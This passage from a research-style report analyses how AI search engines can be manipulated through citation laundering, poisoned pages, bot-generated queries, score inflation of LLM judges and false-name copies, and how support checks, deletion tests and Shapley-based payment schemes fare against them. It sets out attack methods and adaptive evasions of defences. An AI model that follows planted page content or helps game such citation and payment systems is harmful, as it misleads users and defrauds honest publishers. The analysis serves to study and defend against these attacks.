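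A support check compares each claim with the page cited for it. Guo used a separate language model for this check, and it rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers from the main attack. It also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack, a false-alarm rate of 59 percent. Many errors involved sentences that only stated where the information came from, which left no fact to check. Skipping such sentences would help the attacker, because the sentence the attacker adds has a similar form.

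Some of those 29 rejections may have been correct, since the model got more than half of the questions wrong without an attack. Better checkers also exist. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged three to five of the 55 claims that a human annotator considered supported, and together missed one of the 46 unsupported claims. A second annotator was more lenient and accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, but 59 percent is still not a general limit on support checking.

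A laundered claim by definition lacks support in the page it cites, so an accurate check of the claim against that page would catch it. The check would also catch ordinary mistakes, such as the unsupported claims that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews. An engine could withhold or correct such claims without knowing whether an attacker was involved. Guo argues that support checks cannot solve the problem because they examine only the cited page, which is true if the aim is to find the attacker's page.

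Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, are more pessimistic about support checks. They replaced a fact, usually a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the answer still gave the original fact, the model had relied on its memory. Six small models did this for 1.2 to 15.7 percent of claims. The four models that cited regularly attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of these claims, and the support checks they tried were no better than chance at identifying them.

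They attribute this to a structural problem in which a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. Their experiment doesn't fit that explanation well, because the original year no longer appeared in any passage and no citation could agree with it. The checkers seem to have missed a changed number, which a better checker might detect.

### Deleting pages to find the cause

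Guo's own defence calculates the causal citation gap for every answer and flags any answer whose gap exceeds a threshold. In the absence of an attack, 95 percent of answers fall at or below this threshold, which is zero for the main test model. For each flagged answer, the engine removes the most influential page and has the model write a new answer.

| Attack on the main test model | Laundered answers caught | False alarms, as share of answers with citations | Laundering before | Laundering after |
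|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit commands | 77% | 6.4% | 13% | 3% |
| Main attack | 46% | 15.2% | 13% | 7% |

The defence caught six of the 13 answers laundered by the main attack. It missed the other seven because the trusted page had the most influence on them, which made their gap zero. In one of the six it caught, the most influential page was neither the cited page nor the attacker's, so the defence would have removed a legitimate page. The correct answer came back in about 40 percent of flagged cases.

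The method also takes a lot of computation. With three pages, it needs four runs of the model, one with all the pages and one with each page missing, and with ten pages it would need 11. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a more elaborate way to trace an answer to the texts behind it. In tests on poisoned pages, 78 to 89 percent of the texts it identified were malicious, but it took about 1.5 to 2.5 minutes per answer. That is too slow for ordinary searches, though the method could help a search engine's operator investigate a complaint.

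The defence performed worst on models that cite readily. Even without an attack, the page that most influenced Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini was often not the one they cited, so normal gaps were large. A threshold high enough to allow for this caught no laundering, while a threshold of zero produced false alarms in 28 to 45 percent of cases.

Abbas and colleagues found a similar weakness when they used deletion to identify answers that came from the model's memory. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, the standard method of removing one passage at a time told them apart only 54 to 67 percent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 percent. After a passage is removed, the model can still produce the same claim from memory, just as it can from a second page that states the same fact.

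Better training might bring citations closer to the pages that influence the answer, but rewarding correct answers does not seem to be enough. Khan and Bhuyan compared three search agents trained with that reward to their base model. Planted words moved the agents' citations about as often as the base model's, and one agent did slightly worse.

An attacker who knows about the deletion check can adapt to it. Guo added a short, credited quotation from the trusted page to the attack article. False answers fell from 68 to 59 percent, but citations to the trusted page rose from 25 to 40 percent and laundering rose from 13 to 21 percent. After the defence, 12 percent of answers were still laundered, compared with 7 percent before the attacker adapted. The test used only 100 questions, so some of this increase could be chance.

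The number of answers that met the strict causal definition stayed at five, so by that definition the attacker gained nothing, even though eight more answers credited a falsehood to a trusted page. An engine could not simply reject pages that quote other sources, because honest reference pages often do the same.

Replacing the disputed fact, as Abbas and colleagues did, might work better than deleting whole pages. An engine could change 1927 to 1941 on the attacker's page alone and rerun the query. If the answer changed to 1941, the year must have come from that page, even if another page shaped the rest of the sentence. Abbas and colleagues did not test this on attacks, and it would work only for claims with an easily replaced fact. Their method found a suitable number in about 70 percent of short factual answers, but in only 16.5 percent of long explanations. Larger models may also detect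 the change. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model they tested, gave both the altered and the original value, with a note that the source seemed wrong.

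## Payment schemes that reward publishers for being used in answers

AI companies have often paid publishers fixed licence fees, which stay the same however often an answer cites a page, so a publisher can't increase its fee by manipulating citations until it negotiates its next contract. Rijo (2026) reports in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* that the largest deals are worth up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest groups. Pachal (2026) reports in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that these big deals seem to be slowing down, while AI companies are starting to pay publishers when their content appears in answers. Payment by use gives publishers a reason to inflate whatever measure of use the company counts.

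### What each scheme counts

Perplexity began in 2024 by sharing its advertising revenue with publishers. When it showed an advertisement with an answer, a member publisher earned a percentage of the revenue for each of its pages that the answer cited, according to Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers’ share of ad revenue*. Perplexity did not disclose the percentage, but it capped the total for each answer. Two publishing executives put the cap at 25 percent of the revenue.

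If the rate was 10 percent per page and an advertisement brought in $1, two publishers with one cited page each would earn 10 cents each. If one of them got a second page cited, the payments would total 30 cents, exceeding the 25-cent limit. Assuming that Perplexity reduced all payments in proportion, the publisher with two pages would get 16.7 cents and the other 8.3 cents. Perplexity pays for extra citations until the limit is reached, after which they reduce the other publishers' payments. MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers* suggests that this scheme now has little new revenue to divide.

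Perplexity's second scheme, Comet Plus, shares subscription revenue with publishers. Under the terms announced in August 2025, subscribers pay $5 a month, participating publishers share 80 percent and Perplexity keeps the rest. Perplexity also set aside $42.5 million for early partners, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025).

A publisher earns a share when someone visits its site through Perplexity's Comet browser, when one of Comet's search answers cites it, or when Comet's AI assistant uses its content for a task. When Digiday asked whether one of these counts for more than the others, Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, said the details would be specific to its partners (*How Perplexity’s new revenue model works*). The weights are not public, and Digiday's *Here are the hurdles to Perplexity’s pitch as the publisher-friendly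 LLM* reports that publishers questioned how Perplexity would divide the money.

ProRata runs an AI search engine, Gist.ai, that answers only from licensed content. Publishers who sign a partnership agreement share half of the revenue, according to a summary of terms from ProRata (2025). A company executive explains in Ellis (2025), *Newstex-ProRata content licensing partnership for fair AI attribution*, that each publisher's portion depends on how much of an answer comes from claims in its content. This seems closest to paying for support, which would favour the county archive in the Elmford example.

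ProRata's founder, Bill Gross, told Caltech's alumni website that the company pools a month's revenue and sends each partner a statement. In his illustration, the engine handled 42,150,000 queries and used the partner's content in 7,422 of the answers, contributing an average of 23 percent of each. That equals about 1,707 whole answers, or 0.004 percent of the queries. If partners shared $1 million that month and every query counted equally, this one would receive about $40. The partner could not check the count from totals like these, because ProRata scores contributions itself with a proprietary method.

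Google is testing a different rule in its AI contribution pilot, which pays websites whose pages contribute significantly while the model is writing an answer. It doesn't pay for pages that only confirm facts or for links that Google adds after the answer is written, according to the help documentation described by Rijo (2026) in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*. On this wording, the Elmford blog would be paid but the tourist site would not.

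About 100 websites receive these payments. One earns more than $1 million a year, while several smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months. Publishers see a monthly figure in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, but not how Google calculates it (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). The dashboard also has a report, announced in June, that shows how often a site appears in Google's AI features (Google, 2026, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*). Publishers cannot use this report to verify a payment, because a link that Google adds after writing the answer can count as an appearance but earn nothing.

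Other schemes involve an intermediary. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, offers Pay Per Crawl and Pay Per Use, and Microsoft runs a marketplace for publishers' content. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*, notes that these schemes differ from Google's pilot in compensation, owners' control and reporting. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reports that Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026. The collective offers to pay publishers for content used in AI search.

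A charge per crawl applies when an AI company's software fetches a page, whether or not an answer later cites it. Publishers can usually check the charges against their own server logs, which is an advantage over schemes that count events inside the engine. But the lowest rate in the Rijo article on Prebid, an organisation that develops advertising software, is only $0.001 a page. At that rate, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches to match a $50 million licence.

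The table applies the published rules to three situations, assuming the company has not excluded the event as fraudulent. Its entries are inferred from the wording of the rules.

| Scheme | Cited page that did not affect the answer | Uncited page that shaped the answer | Repeated questions from bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed licence fee | No extra pay | No extra pay | No extra pay |
| Perplexity's advertising share | Earns, if an advertisement appeared | Earns nothing | Earn only if they bring in advertising revenue |
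| Comet Plus | Earns | Earns only through a visit or an assistant's task | Earn |
| Gist | Earns if it contains the answer's claims | Earns if it contains the answer's claims | Earn |
| Google's pilot | Earns nothing | Earns | Earn |
| Charge per crawl | Earns for the crawl only | Earns for the crawl only | Earn only if they cause new crawls |

Google's rule removes the reward for a misplaced citation but creates one for hidden influence. Nestaas and colleagues used a news page to steer Bing towards another site. A payment for citations would usually not have reached that page, whereas a payment for contribution could have rewarded it. With citation laundering, the citation payment would go to the trusted page, and the contribution payment would go to the attacker's page if its owner belonged to the scheme.

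In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) object that the compensation rules "remain opaque", with no clear evidence that payment follows a source's relevance to the answer. The secrecy makes the rules harder to exploit, but it also prevents honest members from noticing when anyone, including the company itself, exploits them.

### A fixed pool with one cheating member

Suppose ten publishers share a pool of $10,000 a month according to how often the engine cites them. If $P$ is the pool and $c_i$ is publisher $i$'s number of citations, its income is

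$$\text{income}_i = P\times\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_{10}}$$

Each publisher normally receives 1,000 citations and $1,000. One of them then doubles its citations by manipulating its pages.

| | Cheating member | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Before the manipulation | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Extra citations come on top of the members' existing ones | $1,818 | $909 |
| Extra citations replace other members' citations | $2,000 | $889 |

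In the second row, the honest members lose 9 percent of their income although the engine cites them as often as before, so they can't identify the cause from their own citation counts. If the AI company paid a fixed fee of $1 per citation, the same manipulation would cost it $1,000 and the honest members nothing, so the company would have a stronger motive to investigate.

A larger pool makes the loss harder to notice. If 1,000 publishers share $1 million and one doubles its citations without displacing anyone's, it gains $998 and each of the others loses about $1.

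Publishers can also profit from smaller gains made through permitted rewriting. If one publisher in the ten-publisher pool increased its citations by 37 percent, as AgentGEO did in the laboratory test with retrieval, it would earn $1,321 and the others would earn $964 each. Rewriting 100 pages would cost $49 in model fees at AgentGEO's reported rate. If all ten publishers did this with equal success, each would earn $1,000 again, minus the $49 in fees.

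### Fake questions from bots

A publisher could also create fake demand for its pages without changing them. It would pick a question for which its page is an obvious source and have bots ask it thousands of times. The page could be accurate and the citation correct, so checks for hidden commands, false claims or missing support would find nothing wrong. *When Search Goes Wrong* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found with commercial models that the wording of a question influences which pages an engine cites. An invented name would make this easier, as it did for the Fudan team's planted posts. A publisher could coin a term, explain it on its own site and have bots ask about it.

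When publishers are paid from a pool, a fake question can earn as much as a real one without bringing in any revenue, whereas with shared advertising revenue it earns something only if an advertiser pays.

Suppose a pool had the same prices as Comet Plus but was divided among publishers by citations alone. Each of 1,000 subscribers pays $5 a month, of which $4 goes into the pool, and each subscriber's questions produce 100 citations of member publishers a month. The $4,000 pool then pays 4 cents per citation. If one publisher opens another account for $5 and has a bot ask 100 questions a day, and each answer cites the publisher's page once, the bot produces 3,000 citations in 30 days. The account adds $4 to the pool, and the publisher receives about $117 for those citations.

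The company could remove this profit by dividing each subscriber's $4 only among the pages cited for that subscriber. A $5 account could then return at most $4 to the publisher that opened it. Citations for heavy users would be worth less than citations for light users, which some publishers might consider unfair. The company would also need other controls for fake questions from free or stolen accounts.

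Publishers can lose Google advertising revenue they have not yet received because of visits and clicks that do not come from genuinely interested people, which the industry calls invalid traffic (Rijo, 2026, *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns*). AI companies could likewise delay payments to publishers and cancel suspicious ones. But a malicious rival could then send bots to ask about an honest publisher's pages until the AI company cancelled that publisher's payments.

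Many automated questions are legitimate, such as those marketing companies use to track how AI search presents brands. The analysis in Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* drew on more than 170 million answers from the major engines over 16 weeks, or about 1.5 million a day. A scheme that counted such questions would pay for answers that no customer had asked to read. But excluding all automated questions would also exclude questions from AI agents working for real people, and Comet Plus deliberately pays for those.

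### Swings in ChatGPT's citations

If an AI company tries to detect fraud by looking for publishers whose citations suddenly change, it may also flag publishers affected by changes to its own product. ChatGPT's citations swung sharply in 2026, and at least one swing coincided with a change to the product.

Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI answers, counted the citations in ChatGPT answers that used web search. It found that the number per answer began to fall around 4 March, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3, for all the ChatGPT models it tracked. seoClarity, which sells search-marketing software, studied five countries and saw the same decline in March, followed by a rebound in May.

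The new model may not fully explain the decline. Built In reports that average citations per answer for questions about brands fell from 4.95 to 2.96 between mid-January and early March, so probably much of that decline came before the release. The companies used different questions, which could explain the difference in timing.

Other swings affected particular sites. In August, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations dropped within days, according to Promptwatch data in *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (Axios, 2026). In November, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported that citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90 percent although their Google rankings were stable. Core updates are broad changes to Google's ranking system that can move many sites at once.

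The two kinds of swing would affect payments differently. If every publisher's citations fell by 40 percent, a fixed fee per citation would pay each of them 40 percent less, but a fixed pool would pay them the same. If only one of the ten publishers in the earlier example lost 90 percent of its citations, its income from the pool would fall from $1,000 to $110, and the others would rise to $1,099 each. A model change, with no cheating involved, would therefore move the other publishers' incomes by about 10 percent, roughly as much as the cheating publisher did.

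Changes of this size would make a simple alarm for rising citations unreliable. A publisher that lost 90 percent of its citations and later regained them would show a tenfold rise. If the company set the alarm above that level to avoid accusing such a publisher, it would miss one that had doubled its citations by fraud. Comparing publishers with each other would filter out changes that affect them all, but a fall like Reddit's would still stand out.

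Records of who asked the questions would be better evidence of fraud. Thousands of similar questions from a few new accounts look suspicious even when total citations are normal. The AI company holds those records and has good reason not to share them, since they contain its users' private questions. A publisher that suspects fraud would usually have to ask the company to check its own citation count.

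### The case for paying by use

These weaknesses matter less if the company knows whom it is paying. A spammer can put a page on the open web in minutes, but the page earns nothing unless its owner has joined the scheme. A contract can require honest conduct and let the company withhold payments or expel a member. It also gives publishers future income to protect, which deters sites from attacking in Hu's model.

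Closed membership gives Gist additional protection. Its answers use only licensed pages, so an outsider's poisoned page should not reach the model, although false claims could still enter through readers' comments on a member site. The restriction also leaves Gist with fewer sources to choose from. Comet Plus and Google's pilot limit who gets paid, but their engines also search the open web, so outsiders can still displace members in answers.

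Paying by use also has advantages over fixed fees. It can reach publishers too small to negotiate a large licence, and it sends more money to pages relevant to the questions people ask. One executive told Digiday that Perplexity's advertising share was "uncommonly transparent", and another called it the most obvious model. Some executives expected little revenue soon but thought refusing was risky because AI companies were already taking online content for free.

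Chan told Axios that traditional search pushed publishers to game rankings with clickbait, and that Comet Plus would remove some of that pressure. The argument is strongest for citations and assistant tasks, which can earn publishers money without a tempting headline. It is weaker for visits, which Comet Plus also rewards. The GEO experiments also suggest that publishers paid for citations would adapt their pages to the model instead of writing clickbait.

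Much of the protection depends on keeping the schemes small. Google can probably vet each of the 100 or so websites in its pilot, but vetting the many thousands of sites that AI search cites would be much harder.

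## Dividing payment by each source's contribution to the answer

Academic researchers, unlike Google and ProRata, have published their methods for dividing credit among pages. Two recent proposals use the Shapley value, Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for dividing the result of joint work.

### The Shapley value and its four conditions

Imagine that pages enter the model's input one at a time, and each gets credit for how much it improves the answer on arrival. A page that arrives early may then get all the credit for a fact that a later page repeats. To remove this advantage, the Shapley value averages each page's credit over all possible orders of arrival. For page $i$ out of $m$ pages,

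$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\big[U(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

where $U(I)$ is the value of an answer based on the group of pages $I$, $\pi$ is one of the $m!$ orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the group of pages that arrive before page $i$.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the full answer, so nothing is left over or overspent.
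- Symmetry: two pages get equal credit if each would add the same amount to every group of other pages.
- Null player: a page that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if an answer's value is the sum of several parts, a page's credit is the sum of its credits for those parts.

Deleting each page once, as in the defence from *CiteShade*, fails the first condition when pages repeat each other.

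The conditions ensure a fair division of the value $U$, but someone still has to decide how to measure $U$. The direct way is to have the engine write an answer from every possible group of pages and have a language model grade each answer. Six pages form 64 groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024, so this takes far too much computation for ordinary searches.

### How MaxShapley works

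Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley to avoid generating those extra answers. It needs only the question, the pages and the finished answer, so an outside auditor could repeat the calculation if the AI company disclosed the pages.

First, a language model splits the answer into key points and removes repeats. One test question asked what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The key points were that Shirley Temple played the role and that she served as Chief of Protocol of the United States.

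The language model then scores how well each page supports each key point. The scores are 0 for no support, 0.3 for minimal support, 0.7 for substantial support and 1 for complete support. Under the model's instructions, being on the same topic as the key point is not enough.

A group of pages is worth as much as its best page for each key point:

$$U(I)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\max_{i\in I} v_{i,j}$$

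Here $v_{i,j}$ is page $i$'s support score for key point $j$, $n$ is the number of key points, and $w_j$ is the weight of key point $j$. Patel and colleagues gave all key points equal weight in their tests.

The last step divides this value. Because of additivity, each key point can be handled separately. If the scores for one key point run from lowest to highest as $v_1\le v_2\le\dots\le v_m$, with $v_0=0$, the page in place $r$ gets

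$$\phi_r=\sum_{\ell=1}^{r}\frac{v_\ell-v_{\ell-1}}{m-\ell+1}$$

Suppose page A scores 0.9 for a key point, page B 0.6 and page C 0.3. All three pages reach 0.3, so they split that part of the value equally. A and B split the next 0.3, and A alone gets the rest.

| Part of the score | Pages that reach it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | A, B and C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | A and B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
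| 0.6 to 0.9 | A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Averaging over the six orders of arrival gives the same result. Page B, for example, adds 0.6 in each of the two orders where it arrives first, 0.3 in the one order where only C precedes it, and nothing in the other three. The average is 1.5 ÷ 6, or 0.25.

The shares add up to 0.9, the best page's score. A company could divide each share by that total to split the payment for this key point, which would give A 61 percent, B 28 percent and C 11 percent.

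MaxShapley measures support, although its results are often described as contributions. In the Elmford example, it would give all the credit to the county archive, while the direct method would give it all to the resident's blog. Both divisions meet the four conditions, so we can't use those conditions to decide which page deserves the money.

### Accuracy, cost and stability

Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 100 questions from HotpotQA, 100 from MuSiQue and 95 from MS MARCO. HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several passages, while MS MARCO questions are web search queries. Each question came with six pages. Two people labelled which pages were relevant, agreeing on 85 to 92 percent of labels before they discussed their differences.

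To compare MaxShapley with these labels, the researchers took the same number of its highest-scoring pages as people had marked relevant. They divided the number of pages on both lists by the number on at least one list, so a perfect match scores 1. On MuSiQue, with GPT-4.1 nano, MaxShapley scored 0.88 and used 5.4 percent of the tokens the exact direct method needed. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values from a sample of groups, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to do as well.

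If every question had two relevant pages, picking one right page and one wrong page would score one third. If MaxShapley always picked at least one right page, an average of 0.88 would then mean that it picked both for about 82 percent of questions.

This test shows whether the right pages come out on top, but not whether each gets the right amount. In the three-page example, a split of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10 would score the same as 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. The researchers also compared MaxShapley's full ranking of the pages with the exact method's. The match was strong on HotpotQA and MuSiQue but only moderate on MS MARCO, the collection closest to ordinary web search.

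The exact method is an imperfect standard because grades for whole answers are unstable. In one case, two answers both said that Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and cited the same two books as evidence, but the grading model gave one answer 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. The model had written the higher-scoring answer after receiving one extra, irrelevant page. That page would get credit for the 0.7 improvement when it arrived last. MaxShapley avoids this problem because it grades only one answer's key points.

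MaxShapley can also be unstable, because its scores depend on the order of the pages. In a test on 30 MuSiQue questions, its agreement with the human labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant pages came first than when the pages were in random order. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffled the pages before each call to the model so that no page would consistently benefit from its position.

How the model splits the answer matters about as much. In another test on 30 questions per collection, turning off the step that removes repeated key points raised agreement on MuSiQue from 0.76 to 0.89 but lowered it on MS MARCO from 0.78 to 0.73. Two companies could both use MaxShapley and still pay publishers differently because their instructions for finding key points differ.

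### Grouping similar documents

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, keep the direct method but reduce the number of groups. They tested this approach on Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions about each product. For each question, GPT-4o summarized the eight most relevant reviews and graded how much useful information the summary covered.

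Eight reviews can form 255 non-empty groups. Each group needs its own summary, and the researchers had each summary graded four times to reduce random variation. This cost about $1.30 per question. They estimated that doing the same for the 400 million questions Perplexity handled each month would cost more than $520 million a month.

The Cluster Shapley method first converts each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups reviews into a cluster if their embeddings are close enough, then combines the reviews in each cluster into one document. It calculates a Shapley value for each of these documents and splits that value equally among the reviews in the cluster.

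For a question about a game controller's quality, this method sorted eight reviews into six clusters, which reduced the number of possible groups from 255 to 63. Two reviews that praised the low price and said little about quality formed one cluster. Their exact values were 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley gave each 0.58. The most valuable review, with a value of 1.83, compared the controller with a faulty one from another seller.

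Allowing more distance within a cluster reduces computation but increases error. One setting required 60 percent as much computation as the exact calculation and had an average error of 12 percent. A much looser setting required 2 percent as much and had an average error of 26 percent.

The researchers argue that simpler rules are much less fair. Splitting the value equally among all eight reviews had an average error of 158 percent, and dividing it by relevance to the question had an average error of 32 percent. These percentages exaggerate the difference between the two rules, because even a small overpayment to a nearly worthless review is a large percentage error. In points, the equal split was off by an average of 0.33 and the relevance rule by 0.34, when the average review was worth 1.08. A publisher concerned about total income would have little reason to prefer either rule.

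### What an attacker can change

Patel and colleagues present MaxShapley as a step towards "incentive-compatible" search, which in economics means that honesty is each participant's most profitable choice. However, they prove only that it divides credit according to the four conditions. Those conditions apply to a fixed set of pages and scores, but a publisher can change both.

The table applies MaxShapley's formula to three manipulations by the owner of page C. The results are calculated, not experimental. The last column assumes that the company divides a fixed payment for the answer in proportion to the credits.

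| Situation | A | B | C | C's part of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 11% |
| The answer gains a second key point that only C supports | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.55 | 58% |
| C restates the key point and scores 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 42% |
| An irrelevant page replaces A | None | 0.45 | 0.15 | 25% |

In the second row, the attacker has changed the answer itself. Suppose C gets the model to add a sentence recommending a hotel near the bridge. That sentence becomes a key point, and C gets full credit for it because no other page mentions the hotel. If all key points have equal weight, the recommendation is worth as much as the fact the user asked for. The company could give it less weight, but would need a reliable way to judge which parts of an answer matter.

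In the third row, the attacker has raised C's support score from 0.3 to 0.95. This increases the value of the answer by only 0.05, yet C gains 0.30, of which 0.20 comes from A and 0.05 from B. If the payment for the answer were 9 cents, C's income would rise from 1 cent to about 3.8 cents.

C also earns more for each extra point as its score approaches the top. Between 0.3 and 0.6, C keeps a third of any increase because A and B also reach that range. Between 0.6 and 0.9 it keeps half, and above 0.9 it keeps everything. The formula therefore pays publishers the most for small improvements to pages that are already the best.

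C's higher score could be accurate. Its owner could ask the engine the question, read the answer, and add a sentence to the page that states the same fact. The page would then support the key point, and an accurate scorer should count that support. The engine could already write the answer without the new sentence, but MaxShapley does not test whether the sentence was necessary.

The closest experiment on learning a scorer's criteria is *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied an automatic grader that checks reports for a list of key facts and verifies their citations. A report-writing system given the grader's instructions or its list of facts could achieve nearly perfect scores. The test covered 19 report requests and graded whole reports instead of source pages. A publisher trying to raise its MaxShapley score would have an easier task in one respect, because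 the list of key points comes from an answer that any user can read, though the engine may give a different answer next time.

An attacker could also try to get a high score without supporting the claim. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models as judges of whether passages were relevant to search queries. On a yes-or-no scale, the models rated passages higher than human judges did in 19 to 45 percent of cases, and lower in only 2 to 11 percent. Inserting the query at the start of irrelevant passages led Gemma-3-4B to give most of them the top score, but mostly did not affect Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. Lengthening low-scoring passages without changing their meaning also tended to raise their scores.

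This trick works less well on stronger models. It sometimes fooled GPT-4 in an earlier study, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025). But when Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted queries or keywords into random passages, GPT-4o rated at most 1 percent of them highly relevant. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage worked better. GPT-4o still gave 53 percent of these passages the top score and 98 percent one of the top two scores. An attacker could therefore add advertising to a restated fact and probably lose little credit.

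These studies measured relevance, which is easier to fake than support for a specific claim, and MaxShapley's instructions to the scorer include a warning about the difference. But using small models for scoring would save companies money, and Patel and colleagues recommend considering them for that reason. The small models in these tests were often easier to fool than the larger ones.

In the table's last row, the attacker has changed which pages the model reads. C gains because A is missing, and B gains even more. A gets nothing, and since the formula uses only the pages in the input, the payment record doesn't show that A should have been included. A publisher could cause this by pushing a competitor out during retrieval or reranking.

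Nobody seems to have published an adversarial test of MaxShapley or Cluster Shapley on retrieved pages. Patel and colleagues leave manipulation of key points to future research. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests attacks on Shapley payments, but in a market for training data, where contributors copied their data or split it between several identities.

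Ye and Yoganarasimhan do not test manipulation, but they argue that it would be difficult because AI companies keep their retrieval systems secret and show no ranked list, so a publisher cannot easily tell whether a change helped. They also say publishers cannot directly influence how AI companies write or grade summaries, although they accept that strategic writing and attacks on retrieval remain a concern.

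The experiments with attack pages give reason to doubt this protection. Text on a page can influence the answer directly, and Caville and colleagues improved their attacks using only the answers they received. Secrecy would still slow an attacker who receives one payment figure a month and cannot link it to a particular edit.

### Why false and copied pages earn credit

A contribution score measures how much a source contributed to the displayed answer, whether or not that answer is true. Patel and colleagues state that their scores apply to the answer the user sees, even when the test data include a different, correct one.

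If an attacker gets the engine to say wrongly that the Elmford bridge opened in 1927, the attacker's page is the only one that supports the key point, so it receives all the credit. The archive with the correct date receives none.

The attacker can even earn more for a falsehood than an honest publisher would for the truth. If three pages fully support "1932", each gets a third of the credit for a correct answer. If only the attacker's page gives the invented date "1927" and the answer repeats it, that page gets all the credit and earns three times as much. Ye and Yoganarasimhan consider it an advantage that Shapley values reward unique information, since this encourages publishers to write something new, but invented facts are also unique and earn the same reward.

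Tests of tools for investigating attacks support the prediction that false pages would score highly. *TracLLM* planted five false texts for each question in a large collection, then gave the model the 50 texts that best matched the question. It estimated each text's Shapley value, measuring value by the probability of the model's answer. Planted texts made up 71 to 82 percent of the five highest-scoring texts, and 76 to 89 percent when more orders of adding the texts were sampled. *AttnTrace* (2025), which calculates contributions from the model's attention weights, also gave planted texts higher scores than clean ones.

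The scores in these tests measured causal influence rather than support, and the tests were not about payment. But a company that paid sources according to such scores would have sent most of its largest payments to the attacker.

Measuring answer quality may not solve the problem. The direct method can, in principle, give negative credit to a page that makes the answer worse. In the Amazon experiment, though, the grading model had only the summary and scored it on how much useful information it covered. A detailed lie about a controller's battery life could raise that score. The model would need evidence from outside the summary to detect the lie.

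The same scores could help a company withhold the money. If it delayed payments and learned in the meantime that an answer was false, the scores would show which page had received the credit. With MaxShapley, the company could also set a false key point's weight to zero and recalculate the scores. Both remedies require someone to discover the error before the company pays.

Copying is harder to correct afterwards because the answer may still be accurate. If C copied A's text and also scored 0.9, A's credit would fall from 0.55 to 0.35, even though A's owner did the original work. C would also get 0.35, and B would get 0.20. The symmetry condition requires equal credit for A and C because they would add the same amount to any group. The calculation does not account for who published first.

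Cluster Shapley would put the original and the copy in one cluster and divide the cluster's value equally between them. It might do the same if someone copied the Elmford archive's page but changed 1932 to 1927. The two pages' embeddings could be so similar that the false page would receive half of the archive's credit.

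## Collecting several shares through copies and false names

Payment by contribution gives each page its own share, so a publisher can try to collect several shares by publishing the same page under several names. This is a false-name attack, also called a Sybil attack. The attack is older than AI search. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) lists earlier research on it in auctions and in games where groups divide a joint result.

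### One page under three names

In the MaxShapley example, pages A, B and C support a key point with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and receive 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10. Suppose B's owner publishes the page on three sites that look unrelated, and the engine retrieves all three. All five pages now split the first 0.3 of the value, A and the three copies of B split the next 0.3, and A alone still receives the last 0.3.

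| Part of the score | Pages that reach it | A | Each B page | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | A, three B pages and C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | A and three B pages | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.435 | 0.135 | 0.06 |

B's owner now receives 3 × 0.135 = 0.405 instead of 0.25. The total is still 0.9, so the extra 0.155 comes from A, which loses 0.115, and C, which loses 0.04. If the company paid 9 cents for this answer, B's owner would earn about 4 cents instead of 2.5.

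The damage could be greater in an engine that reads only a few pages. If the engine read only three pages and these were the three copies, B's owner would receive the whole payment, and the answer would be based on weaker evidence than A could have supplied.

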